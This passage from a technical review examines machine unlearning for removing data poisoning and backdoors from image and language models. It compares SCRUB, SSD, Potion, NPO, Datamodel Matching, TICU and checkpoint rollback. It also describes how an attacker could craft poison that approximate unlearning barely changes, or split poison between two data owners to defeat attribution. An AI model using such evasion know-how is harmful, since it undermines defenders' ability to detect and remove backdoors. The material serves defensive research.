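Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples move the model further from the retrained one than the same number of clean samples would, so unlearning runs out of compute before it reaches the retrained model. They tested this with logistic regression on features from a ResNet-18 trained on clean data. They trained the regression with and without 384 poisoned samples and summed the absolute changes in its parameters, then did the same for 384 random clean samples. Removing the poison changed the parameters much more, for both targeted and indiscriminate attacks.

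In a separate linear-regression experiment, matching the shift from 1,000 poisoned samples required removing 3,200 clean ones. The clean data was split evenly between two labelling rules, and all 3,200 samples came from the same half. Removing a random selection from the whole dataset would probably have moved the model less.

There is good evidence that poison causes a larger shift, at least in these simple models, but it is less clear that the larger shift explains why unlearning fails. On a parabola with curvature $C$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ closes a fraction $\eta C$ of the remaining distance at each step, so it needs the same number of steps to cover 90% of any distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes 22 steps if the curvature is 1 and about 2,300 if it is 0.01. A longer distance leaves a larger error at the end, but low curvature slows progress far more.

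### Can clean data undo the shift?

Their other explanation is that poison moves the model in directions that clean data can't correct. Fine-tuning a linear model on the retain set can only move the weights along combinations of the retained inputs, so if no retained image contains the trigger, the weight on the trigger gets no gradient.

A penalty on large weights would shrink it, but very slowly. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran descent on the retain set with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight penalty of 0.0005, and momentum of 0.9, which makes steps about ten times as long. If they used batches of 128 images, a weight with no other gradient would shrink by about 2% in ten epochs and take about 360 epochs to halve, several times as long as the original training.

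They tested the explanation on 10,000 synthetic samples with 1,000 features, comparing the gradient on clean samples with the direction from the poisoned model to the retrained one. For poisoned samples, the two were nearly at right angles. However, the design of the data makes this result likely. The first 50 features had a variance of 1 and the other 950 a variance of 0.0001, so when weights are displaced by the same distance, the clean gradient is 10,000 times smaller for those 950 features. It would therefore do almost nothing to reverse the effect of any poison that moved those weights.

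That is a fair model of a trigger that never occurs in clean data, but the experiment used indiscriminate poison, and the ResNet-18 results don't fit it well. On that network, plain descent on clean data did best against indiscriminate poison, covering 80% to 87% of the distance. For the Gaussian poison, noisy descent, which also uses only clean data, came closest to retraining. Neither explanation has been tested directly on a backdoor in a deep network.

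If the direction explanation holds for backdoors, an owner should do better by using the poisoned samples themselves to find the direction. This is consistent with experiments on CLIP, in which Abdelraheem and colleagues computed the update from triggered images and cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2% or less.

### When the owner has found only part of the poison

All the experiments above assume that the owner has a complete list of the poisoned samples. If the list is incomplete, the retrained model may still have the backdoor, so it helps to also compare the unlearned model with one retrained without any poison, though the owner can't produce that model.

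Suppose a poisoned model has an ASR of 99%. Retraining without the known half of the poison lowers it to 97%, and retraining without any of the poison would lower it to 1.2%. An unlearned model with an ASR of 10% greatly overshoots the first retrained model, since its ASR has dropped 44.5 times as far, but it has achieved only 91% of the drop to the fully clean model. An owner who wants to stop the attack should prefer the unlearned model to the one retrained without the known half.

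The earlier logistic-regression example shows how little poison it takes to keep a backdoor. Its 80 poisoned images raised the probability of "airplane" from 10% to 90%. If the owner finds 64 of them and retrains without those, the remaining 16 keep the probability at 65%. The owner would have to find 73 to bring it below 50%.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested this in image classifiers. The researchers turned 0.3% of the pixels white in 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the set, and relabelled those images as class 0. They then gave each unlearning method a random subset of the poisoned images, from 10% to 100% of them in steps of 10. Retraining without that subset didn't improve accuracy on triggered images when it contained less than 80% of the poisoned images, and even 80% wasn't enough to remove the backdoor. SCRUB and fine-tuning, which also train on the retained data,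 did poorly too.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison, or 50 images. It estimates how sensitive the loss is to each parameter $\theta_i$, both on the forget set ($F_i$) and on the retained data ($R_i$). When $F_i/R_i$ exceeds a threshold, it shrinks the parameter:

$$\theta_i\;\to\;\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda R_i}{F_i},\,1\right)\theta_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda=1$, a parameter that is 800 times as important for the poison as for the retained data shrinks to 1/800 of its value. Ratios that high did occur in the backdoored network, which suggests that a few parameters carried much of the link between the trigger and the false label. A small sample of the poison is enough to find them.

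SSD shrinks parameters but never changes their sign, so it can't overshoot in a simple model where the retrained weight on the trigger is zero. It can still damage other behaviour. SSD lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while retraining raised it slightly on both.

The method also failed when the experimenters swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs. The highest importance ratio in that test was below 200, and the damage seemed spread over many parameters. Retraining improved steadily on this task as more of the wrong labels were identified, so the 80% result doesn't hold for all kinds of bad data.

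To choose each method's settings, the experimenters averaged accuracy on a validation set and the share of known poisoned images whose predicted class had changed. The second score is practical because it doesn't require the true labels. But it counts a change to another wrong class as much as a correction, so it can reward trigger shifting.

With only two classes, a misclassified triggered image cannot move to another wrong class. On lymph node scans labelled by whether they contain cancer, SCRUB did well even when little of the poison had been identified. The accuracy measure covered triggered images of both classes, so it would have shown if SCRUB had only reversed the trigger's effect.

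Later in 2024, Schoepf and Foster developed a variant of SSD that cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% in their own tests. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still says that existing methods degrade rapidly when less than 80% of the manipulated data is known, but that statement summarises earlier experiments.

### Finding the poison from one bad prediction

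The 80% figure comes from random subsets of one kind of poison. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Delta-Influence* that which samples the owner removes can matter more than how many. Their method starts from a single test image that the attack made the model misclassify, and uses influence functions to look for the training images responsible.

An ordinary influence score estimates how much training image $z_i$ affected the loss on the misclassified image $z$. Li and colleagues found that high scores alone pointed to too many clean images and missed some of the poison. They therefore gave $z$ a random label, altered it by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and calculated how the score changed:

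$$\Delta_i=\mathrm{Infl}(z_i,\text{altered }z)-\mathrm{Infl}(z_i,z)$$

The score fell consistently for poisoned images because the alteration broke the link between the misclassified image and the attacker's label. It showed no clear trend for clean images. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags a training image if its score falls sharply in nearly all of them.

The three attacks were a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, and Witches' Brew, and each poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

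| Attack | Share of poison found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.1% | 17.6% | about 2,800 |
| Faint pattern | 100% | 13.3% | about 3,800 |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | about 2,900 |

Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all three cases, and in three more on CIFAR-100. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing them stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 80.6% instead left it working every time. On CIFAR-100, the method found 62.4% of the poisoned images, and removing each part had the same effect as on CIFAR-10.

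Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the Witches' Brew images make the attack work. The comparison isn't quite even, because the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images and the other set had none. Some of those may have helped the attack by resembling its target. Still, a model retrained without a fifth of the poison can be free of the attack, so an owner with an incomplete list of the poison can't assume the retrained model is safe or unsafe.

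They then compared retraining with four approximate methods for removing the same flagged images. Retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining images removed the attacks and preserved accuracy. SCRUB and SSD also removed the attacks but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. A method that trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the flagged images failed to remove the attacks.

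The drops in accuracy make sense given how many flagged images were clean. Like the real airplanes in the CIFAR-10 forget set, the clean images have a low target loss, so a method that pushes the model away from its original answers on the whole forget set will overshoot on them. Retraining and fine-tuning simply omit these images from training, which does little harm.

The success of fine-tuning conflicts with Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, in which gradient descent on clean data failed to remove Witches' Brew from the same type of network. They trained for at most ten epochs at a low learning rate, so more epochs or a higher learning rate might have worked. The *Delta-Influence* experiments also left the flagged clean images out of fine-tuning, which may have helped.

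### Unlearning as a test of who supplied the poison

Investigators can also use unlearning to work out where poison came from. They unlearn one group of samples and check whether the model still makes the suspicious prediction. If the prediction goes away, they blame that group. This works only if unlearning has the same effect as training without the group.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) examines two methods of this type. Poison Forensics sorts training samples into clusters by their gradients and approximately unlearns each cluster with first-order updates. If the suspicious prediction doesn't change, Poison Forensics treats the cluster as harmless. Camel similarly unlearns one owner's data at a time, for models trained on private datasets from several owners.

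Rose and colleagues observe that the objective in both methods differs significantly from true unlearning, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. For example, an attacker might design poison that the approximate update barely affects. The update would then undershoot and leave the prediction unchanged, so the poisoned samples would appear harmless. Overshooting could instead lead investigators to blame an honest data owner. If unlearning that owner's data moves the model far beyond the retrained one, the damage to the model might change the suspicious prediction.

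Even exact removal can fail as a test of which owners supplied poisoned data. Rose and colleagues show that in an idealised setting it fails catastrophically when the attacker puts copies of the poison in just two owners' datasets. In the logistic-regression example, if two owners each supply 40 of the 80 poisoned images, retraining without one owner's data lowers the probability of "airplane" only from 90% to 82%. The model still classifies the patched frog as an airplane, so neither owner is identified. Retraining without both owners' data would lower the probability to 10%.

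A more accurate unlearning method would not help, because it would give the same 82%. The investigators would have to remove both owners' data together, and with many owners there are too many combinations to try. Rose and colleagues' own method removes no data. It compares the gradient on the suspicious prediction with the gradients on each owner's training samples, and ranks the owners by how closely their most relevant samples match.

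## How can an update be made to stop at the retrained model?

If the owner knew how the retrained model would answer each poisoned sample, they could train the existing model to give the same answers and then stop. Since they don't know, every method needs another target. Some methods stop when a score the owner can measure reaches a chosen value, and some weaken the updates as unlearning proceeds. Others estimate the retrained model's answers, copy the model's own answers to clean inputs, or return to a copy of the model that the owner saved before the attack. Robust Gradient Ascent, task vectors and the "simplest model that fits" in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* also substitute for the unknown answers.

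### SCRUB and rewinding

SCRUB, a method by Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, trains the model to move away from its original class probabilities on the forget set and to keep them on the retain set. Like gradient ascent, it doesn't specify how far the probabilities on the forget set should move.

A version called SCRUB+R adds a stopping rule. The owner saves a copy of the model after each epoch of unlearning and lets the process run to the end, when the error on the forget set is usually too high. They then measure the final model's error on held-out samples of the same kind as the forget set, to estimate the error a retrained model would make on the forget set. They rewind to the saved copy whose forget-set error is closest to that estimate. If the held-out error is 8%, and the forget-set error after each of five epochs was 1%, 3%, 9%, 25% and 60%, they keep the third copy.

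This rule makes sense for ordinary samples, because a retrained model treats deleted samples much like any others it hasn't seen. It doesn't work for poisoned samples with false labels. If the owner uses ordinary held-out images and the model gets 7% of them wrong, they would rewind to a copy that gets 7% of the false labels "wrong", which means it still calls 93% of the poisoned images airplanes. If they instead use new images with the patch and the false label, the final model will reject the false label about as often on these as on the forget set, so the rule would keep the final copy, however far it has overshot.

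Rewinding also picks one saved copy of the model for the whole forget set, though each sample needs its own stopping point. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual CIFAR-10 images during SCRUB and found that the model's outputs on them reached the retrained models' range at different times, and for many images then went past it.

### Potion's over-forgetting buffer

Schoepf and Foster designed Potion for model owners who have found only some of the poisoned samples. It builds on selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retained data. Lowering SSD's threshold makes it shrink more parameters, so the owner must choose how low to set it.

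They can't decide by watching accuracy on the retain set, because it still contains undiscovered poison. As the backdoor disappears, the model stops giving those images their false labels, and measured accuracy falls even though the model has improved. Potion uses accuracy on the known poison instead, counting the false label as correct. The search has four steps:

1. Calculate every parameter's importance for the known poison and for the training set. This takes most of the time, but the owner does it only once.
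2. Set a high threshold, so that SSD shrinks few parameters.
3. Apply the shrinking to the poisoned model and measure its accuracy on the known poison.
4. If that accuracy is still above 20% of its original value, lower the threshold slightly and try again from the poisoned model.

The 20% over-forgetting buffer allows for the poisoned images that really are airplanes. The model would have to misclassify these to bring its accuracy on the poisoned images down to zero. Schoepf and Foster reasoned that about a tenth of the labels would be correct and doubled that to be cautious.

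The buffer is therefore a guess at what a clean model would do, which can be checked on CIFAR-10. By the earlier estimate, a clean model would classify about 10% of the poison as "airplane". With a hundred classes, the same reasoning gives about 1%, and if the attacker avoids real airplanes, it gives less than 1% even on CIFAR-10. A buffer of 20% is too high in all these cases, so the search tends to stop early.

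Potion also changes how SSD estimates importance. If the estimate of a parameter's importance for the retained data is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes huge and SSD shrinks a parameter that the model needs. Potion measures how strongly each parameter affects the length of the network's output vector:

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

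An earlier variant of SSD squared the length, which made extreme ratios more common. Neither variant needs labels.

Schoepf and Foster tested Potion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images carrying a small white patch. The table shows accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. The middle columns show averages over cases where the owner knew of 10% to 100% of the poisoned images.

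| Method | Triggered accuracy, 10–100% known | Change in clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy, one image known | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |

On average, Potion covered 0.92 of the distance to the fully clean model. It covered 3.4 times the distance to the model retrained with only the known poison removed, a large but deliberate overshoot. The search took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

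Doubling the search setting at each step, instead of raising it by 10%, increased triggered accuracy from 93.7% to 95.6%, but the loss of clean accuracy also grew from 1.4 to 1.8 points. With only one known image, the larger steps raised triggered accuracy from 68% to 81%. Larger steps are more likely to go well past the 20% threshold, so the improvement suggests that the threshold stops the search too early. With a single known image, the score can only be 0% or 100%, so the search stops as soon as that one prediction changes.

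In further tests on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, Potion did about as well on a patch that moved between corners (97.7%) as on a fixed one (97.3%). It did worse on a sine wave spread across the whole image (80.8%) and on the patch in the thousand-class ImageNet dataset (70.8%).

### Negative Preference Optimization

Ascent on the usual loss keeps pushing at nearly full strength after the unwanted output has become unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed a loss that pushes less and less. Their method, NPO, adapts a way of training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected ones. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives the unwanted output, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

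$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

where the average runs over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Differentiating gives the same gradient as ascent on each sample, multiplied by the weight

$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and falls towards zero with $r$. Here it is for a patched frog that the original model called an airplane with near certainty:

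| Probability of "airplane" now | Weight, $\beta=1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One in a million | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

In the earlier example, ascent acts directly on the margin with a learning rate of 1, and the retrained model gives "airplane" a probability of 1%. Plain ascent takes only one or two steps to go from 2% to 0.5%, so the owner could easily miss the moment to stop. NPO with $\beta=1$ takes about 77. Going from 1% to one in a million takes plain ascent nine or ten steps and NPO about half a million steps. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO loses most of this advantage and takes only about two steps to go from 2% to 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

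NPO provably approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In the example, the margin eventually falls linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

But the loss still has no minimum at the retrained model. It keeps falling as $r$ falls and would reach zero only if the unwanted output became impossible. NPO gives the owner more time to stop, but no way to tell when to do so. It also initially weights every sample equally, including the real airplanes whose label is correct.

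Zhang and colleagues mainly tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to a retrained one, then moved it away and destroyed its general usefulness. NPO gave reasonable results even when they removed half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with 10%. TOFU has no triggers, however, and in the backdoor tests by Chapagain and colleagues, NPO sometimes reversed the trigger, which slower divergence alone can't prevent.

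### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Datamodel Matching, the method of Georgiev and colleagues, replaces the missing target with an estimate of it. They first asked what would happen if the owner did have the retrained model's outputs. In this thought experiment, which they call oracle matching, the owner trains the existing model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set to minimise

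$$\lVert f_x(\theta)-f_x^{\text{retrained}}\rVert^2$$

where $f_x$ is the list of class scores for image $x$. This loss is zero when the two models agree, so the push on a sample disappears as its output reaches the target. More training then normally leaves the sample where it is. When Georgiev and colleagues repeated their tracking of individual images, overshooting was frequent with SCRUB and rare with oracle matching.

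Suppose a linear regression has a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and no retained sample contains the trigger. During ordinary descent on the retain set, only the penalty acts on the trigger's weight, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in that weight by $1-2\eta\lambda$. Oracle matching multiplies it by $1-2\eta c$, where $c$ is the sum of the squared trigger feature over the poisoned samples. With $\eta=0.01$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $c=10$, oracle matching leaves 11% of the error after ten steps, and descent leaves 99.8%.

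Georgiev and colleagues also simulated deleting five samples in a convex problem with 100 samples and 400 features. Combined ascent and descent approached the retrained model quickly and then moved away from it, while oracle matching converged. In convex problems, the owner can partly fix ascent by stopping when the gradient on the retain set is small. The researchers see no obvious equivalent for deep networks.

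To estimate the missing outputs, they use data attribution, which predicts how a model's outputs depend on its training samples. They train many networks on random halves of the training set and record each network's output on image $x$. A linear regression then gives every training sample $i$ a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$, the amount by which including it changes that output. The predicted output after removal is

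$$h(x)=f_x(\theta)-\sum_{i\in S_F}\beta_i(x)$$

Datamodel Matching fine-tunes the model to match $h(x)$ instead of the true retrained outputs.

Georgiev and colleagues compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10 and on a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Datamodel Matching came close to full retraining on the KLoM metric and did better than every earlier gradient-based method they tried. Several of those methods scored worse than leaving the model alone. The largest remaining mismatch was on some of the retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly reversed the original network's overfitting to those images.

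Counting only each sample's effect on its own prediction worked for random forget sets but not for groups of similar images, where the samples reinforce one another. For these groups, multiplying all the coefficients by about 0.9 slightly improved the match, which suggests that the predictions themselves went a little too far.

Fine-tuning with the true outputs took less than 5% of the compute of retraining, while a partly retrained network needed more than 60% to match the forget set equally well. These figures exclude the compute used to build the attribution model. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks to build theirs, and found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. If training on half the data takes half the compute, 1,000 networks take as much as 500 full training runs, and the owner would need more than 500 separate removals to save that much.

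TRAK, an attribution method that approximates influence functions, used about a thousandth of the compute of the full version. The result matched the retrained model less closely, though still more closely than earlier methods did. But Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much compute as training the original model. An owner who wants to remove one backdoor once would do better to retrain.

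None of their forget sets contained a backdoor, and there is reason to expect the linear estimate to fall short on one. If 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, nearly all random halves of the training set contain between 2,400 and 2,600 of them. The backdoor would probably work in every network trained on these halves, so the regression would have no examples of networks without it.

The earlier logistic-regression example illustrates the error. Its 80 poisoned images raised the probability of "airplane" from 10% to 90%. Random halves of the training set contain about 40 of them, and near that number each poisoned image changes the margin by only about 0.025. Multiplying by 80 gives a predicted drop in the margin of about 2.0, but retraining lowers it by 4.4. A model that matched the prediction exactly would still give "airplane" a probability of about 55%.

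### Copying the model's own clean answers

If the owner knows the trigger, another target costs almost nothing. They can take a clean text, add the trigger, and train the model to give the same answer to both versions. This is Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), by Chapagain and colleagues. Its loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}+0.05\,\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2$$

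The first term is the usual loss on clean texts. The second is the KL divergence between the two versions' class probabilities, taken in both directions. The third penalises differences in direction between the two versions' internal representations. The last keeps the parameters near those of the poisoned model, $\theta_t$.

The second term is zero only when the trigger has no effect on the probabilities. If the KL divergence for a pair of texts is at most $\epsilon$, no class's probability can differ between them by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the limit is 10 percentage points. This limit rules out both a large shift to another class and a large return to the attacker's class, but only for triggers like those used in training.

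Chapagain and colleagues poisoned 10% of the texts outside the target class. They used a clustering method to find suspicious texts and estimated the trigger from those, without giving TICU the true list of poisoned texts.

AG News has four topics, so it can be used to check whether triggered articles shift to a third class. The table gives results for two of the five language models. The last column estimates how many of all triggered articles the model gets wrong without choosing the attacker's class, assuming the 1,000 test articles are evenly divided among the topics.

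| Model and trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered accuracy | Retrained triggered accuracy | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 90.7% | 9.3% | 90.4% | 89.6% | 2.6% |
| BERT, phrase | 90.7% | 10.0% | 90.4% | 89.3% | 2.1% |
| BERT, sentence structure | 91.0% | 20.0% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, word | 90.4% | 9.3% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, phrase | 89.7% | 10.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% | 2.7% |
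| Qwen2 7B, sentence structure | 90.0% | 28.7% | 75.6% | 80.9% | 2.9% |

The values in the last column are all small, so TICU didn't move the trigger to another topic on a large scale. Most of the remaining errors go to the attacker's class. With the word trigger on BERT, that class receives 7.0 of the 9.6 points of error, whereas the average class would receive a quarter. Part of the backdoor may remain, but models may also just often choose the attacker's topic by mistake. The retrained models' ASR would settle this, but Chapagain and colleagues report only those models' triggered accuracy.

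TICU's triggered accuracy was within about five points of the retrained model's in 42 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. It was higher than the retrained model's in 20 combinations, by at most 2.3 points. The clearest failure was an undershoot in the same Mistral 7B case where Robust Gradient Ascent also fell short. DistilBERT's results on hate speech with the fixed phrase are puzzling because its ASR is 60.3% but its triggered accuracy is 95.3%. Both can be right only if less than 8% of the test texts are outside the target class.

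A model that ignored the trigger completely would overshoot the retrained model in some cases. When the trigger is a sentence structure, a retrained model does worse on texts rewritten into that structure than on clean ones, so a model that gave identical answers to both would do better than the retrained one. The owner would probably welcome this, but it means the target is a model that ignores the trigger, which isn't always the retrained one.

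TICU also took a fair amount of computation in these experiments. Chapagain and colleagues trained the poisoned models for five epochs and ran TICU for ten, with two versions of each text. If retraining takes five epochs, it would have been faster than TICU. TICU could still save time for an owner whose original training run was long.

### Going back to before the attack

Checkpoint rollback goes back through the original training, rather than through the unlearning run as SCRUB's rewinding does. If the poison entered at a known time, the owner can restore the last copy saved before then and replay the rest of the training with clean data. This avoids overshooting because the owner doesn't have to estimate how large an update to make. The result is what training would have produced without the attack, apart from randomness in the replay.

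*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, 2026) compared rollback with gradient ascent on neural networks that control electric-car chargers and solar inverters. From epoch 900 to epoch 949, the attacker replaced the training labels with destructive settings, such as making the chargers draw full power at all times. The attack used no trigger, so it was poisoning without a backdoor.

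For rollback, Haider and colleagues restored the copy from just before epoch 900 and replayed the 50 affected epochs. For ascent, they took 300 gradient ascent steps on the loss for the poisoned samples, then fine-tuned for 1,500 epochs on clean data. They also retrained from scratch for 3,000 epochs. The share of the distance covered, $s$, is calculated from their averages. The last row covers only the charging controller.

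| Measure | Poisoned | Retrained | Ascent | $s$ | Rollback | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the poisoned labels | 0.003 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Error on clean data | 0.21 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| Outputs that break a physical limit | 34.2% | 0.9% | 18.7% | 0.47 | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Power not equal to voltage times current | 0% | 21.1% | 66.3% | 3.14 | 25.7% | 1.22 |

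Ascent looks nearly as good as rollback on the first two measures but much worse on the others. The poisoned charging controller always set voltage, current and power to 1, which happens to satisfy the rule in the last row. Ascent pushed the controller away from those values without linking the three outputs, so the controller broke the rule about three times as often as the retrained one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ascent, because the original training, the replay and the retraining all included a penalty for breaking physical rules, but the fine-tuning after ascent didn't. When Haider and colleagues added the penalty to both ascent and fine-tuning, only 1.4% of outputs broke a limit, which is better than rollback. Much of the gap may come from the missing penalty. The voltage results for the simulated power grid are harder to use, because the paper gives ascent's time outside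 safe limits as 26.3% in one place and 100% in another.

Rollback took 2 seconds for the charging controller because it had to replay only 50 epochs. Most backdoor experiments wouldn't allow this. When the poison is in the dataset from the start, the network trains on it in the first epoch, so the last clean copy is the untrained network and rolling back means retraining in full.

Even when a large language model sees each document only once, as is often the case, rolling back to a copy from before the poisoning avoids little retraining if the poison is scattered through the data. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random among 260 billion tokens, the first one appears after about 1 billion tokens on average, so the owner would have to replay more than 99% of the training. Rollback is more promising when the poison arrived late, for example in a fine-tuning dataset. Haider and colleagues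 add that an owner may discover an attack only weeks or months later, when the old copy may no longer exist or the attacker may have altered it.

### What each method needs

| Method | Poison the owner must identify | Other requirements | Backdoor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB with rewinding | All of it | Clean retain set, held-out samples of the same kind, copies saved during unlearning | SCRUB itself, on images |
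| Potion | Some of it, at best more than one sample | Training data, which may still contain poison, and a guess at how many false labels are correct by chance | Yes, on images |
| NPO | All of it, if training also uses the retain set | The original model's probabilities and a separate way to decide when to stop | Yes, on text |
| Datamodel Matching | All of it | The training set and an attribution model | No |
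| TICU | Enough to work out the trigger | Clean samples to which the owner can add the trigger | Yes, on text |
| Rollback and replay | Enough to exclude it from the replay | The date of the attack, an untouched earlier copy and clean training data | No |
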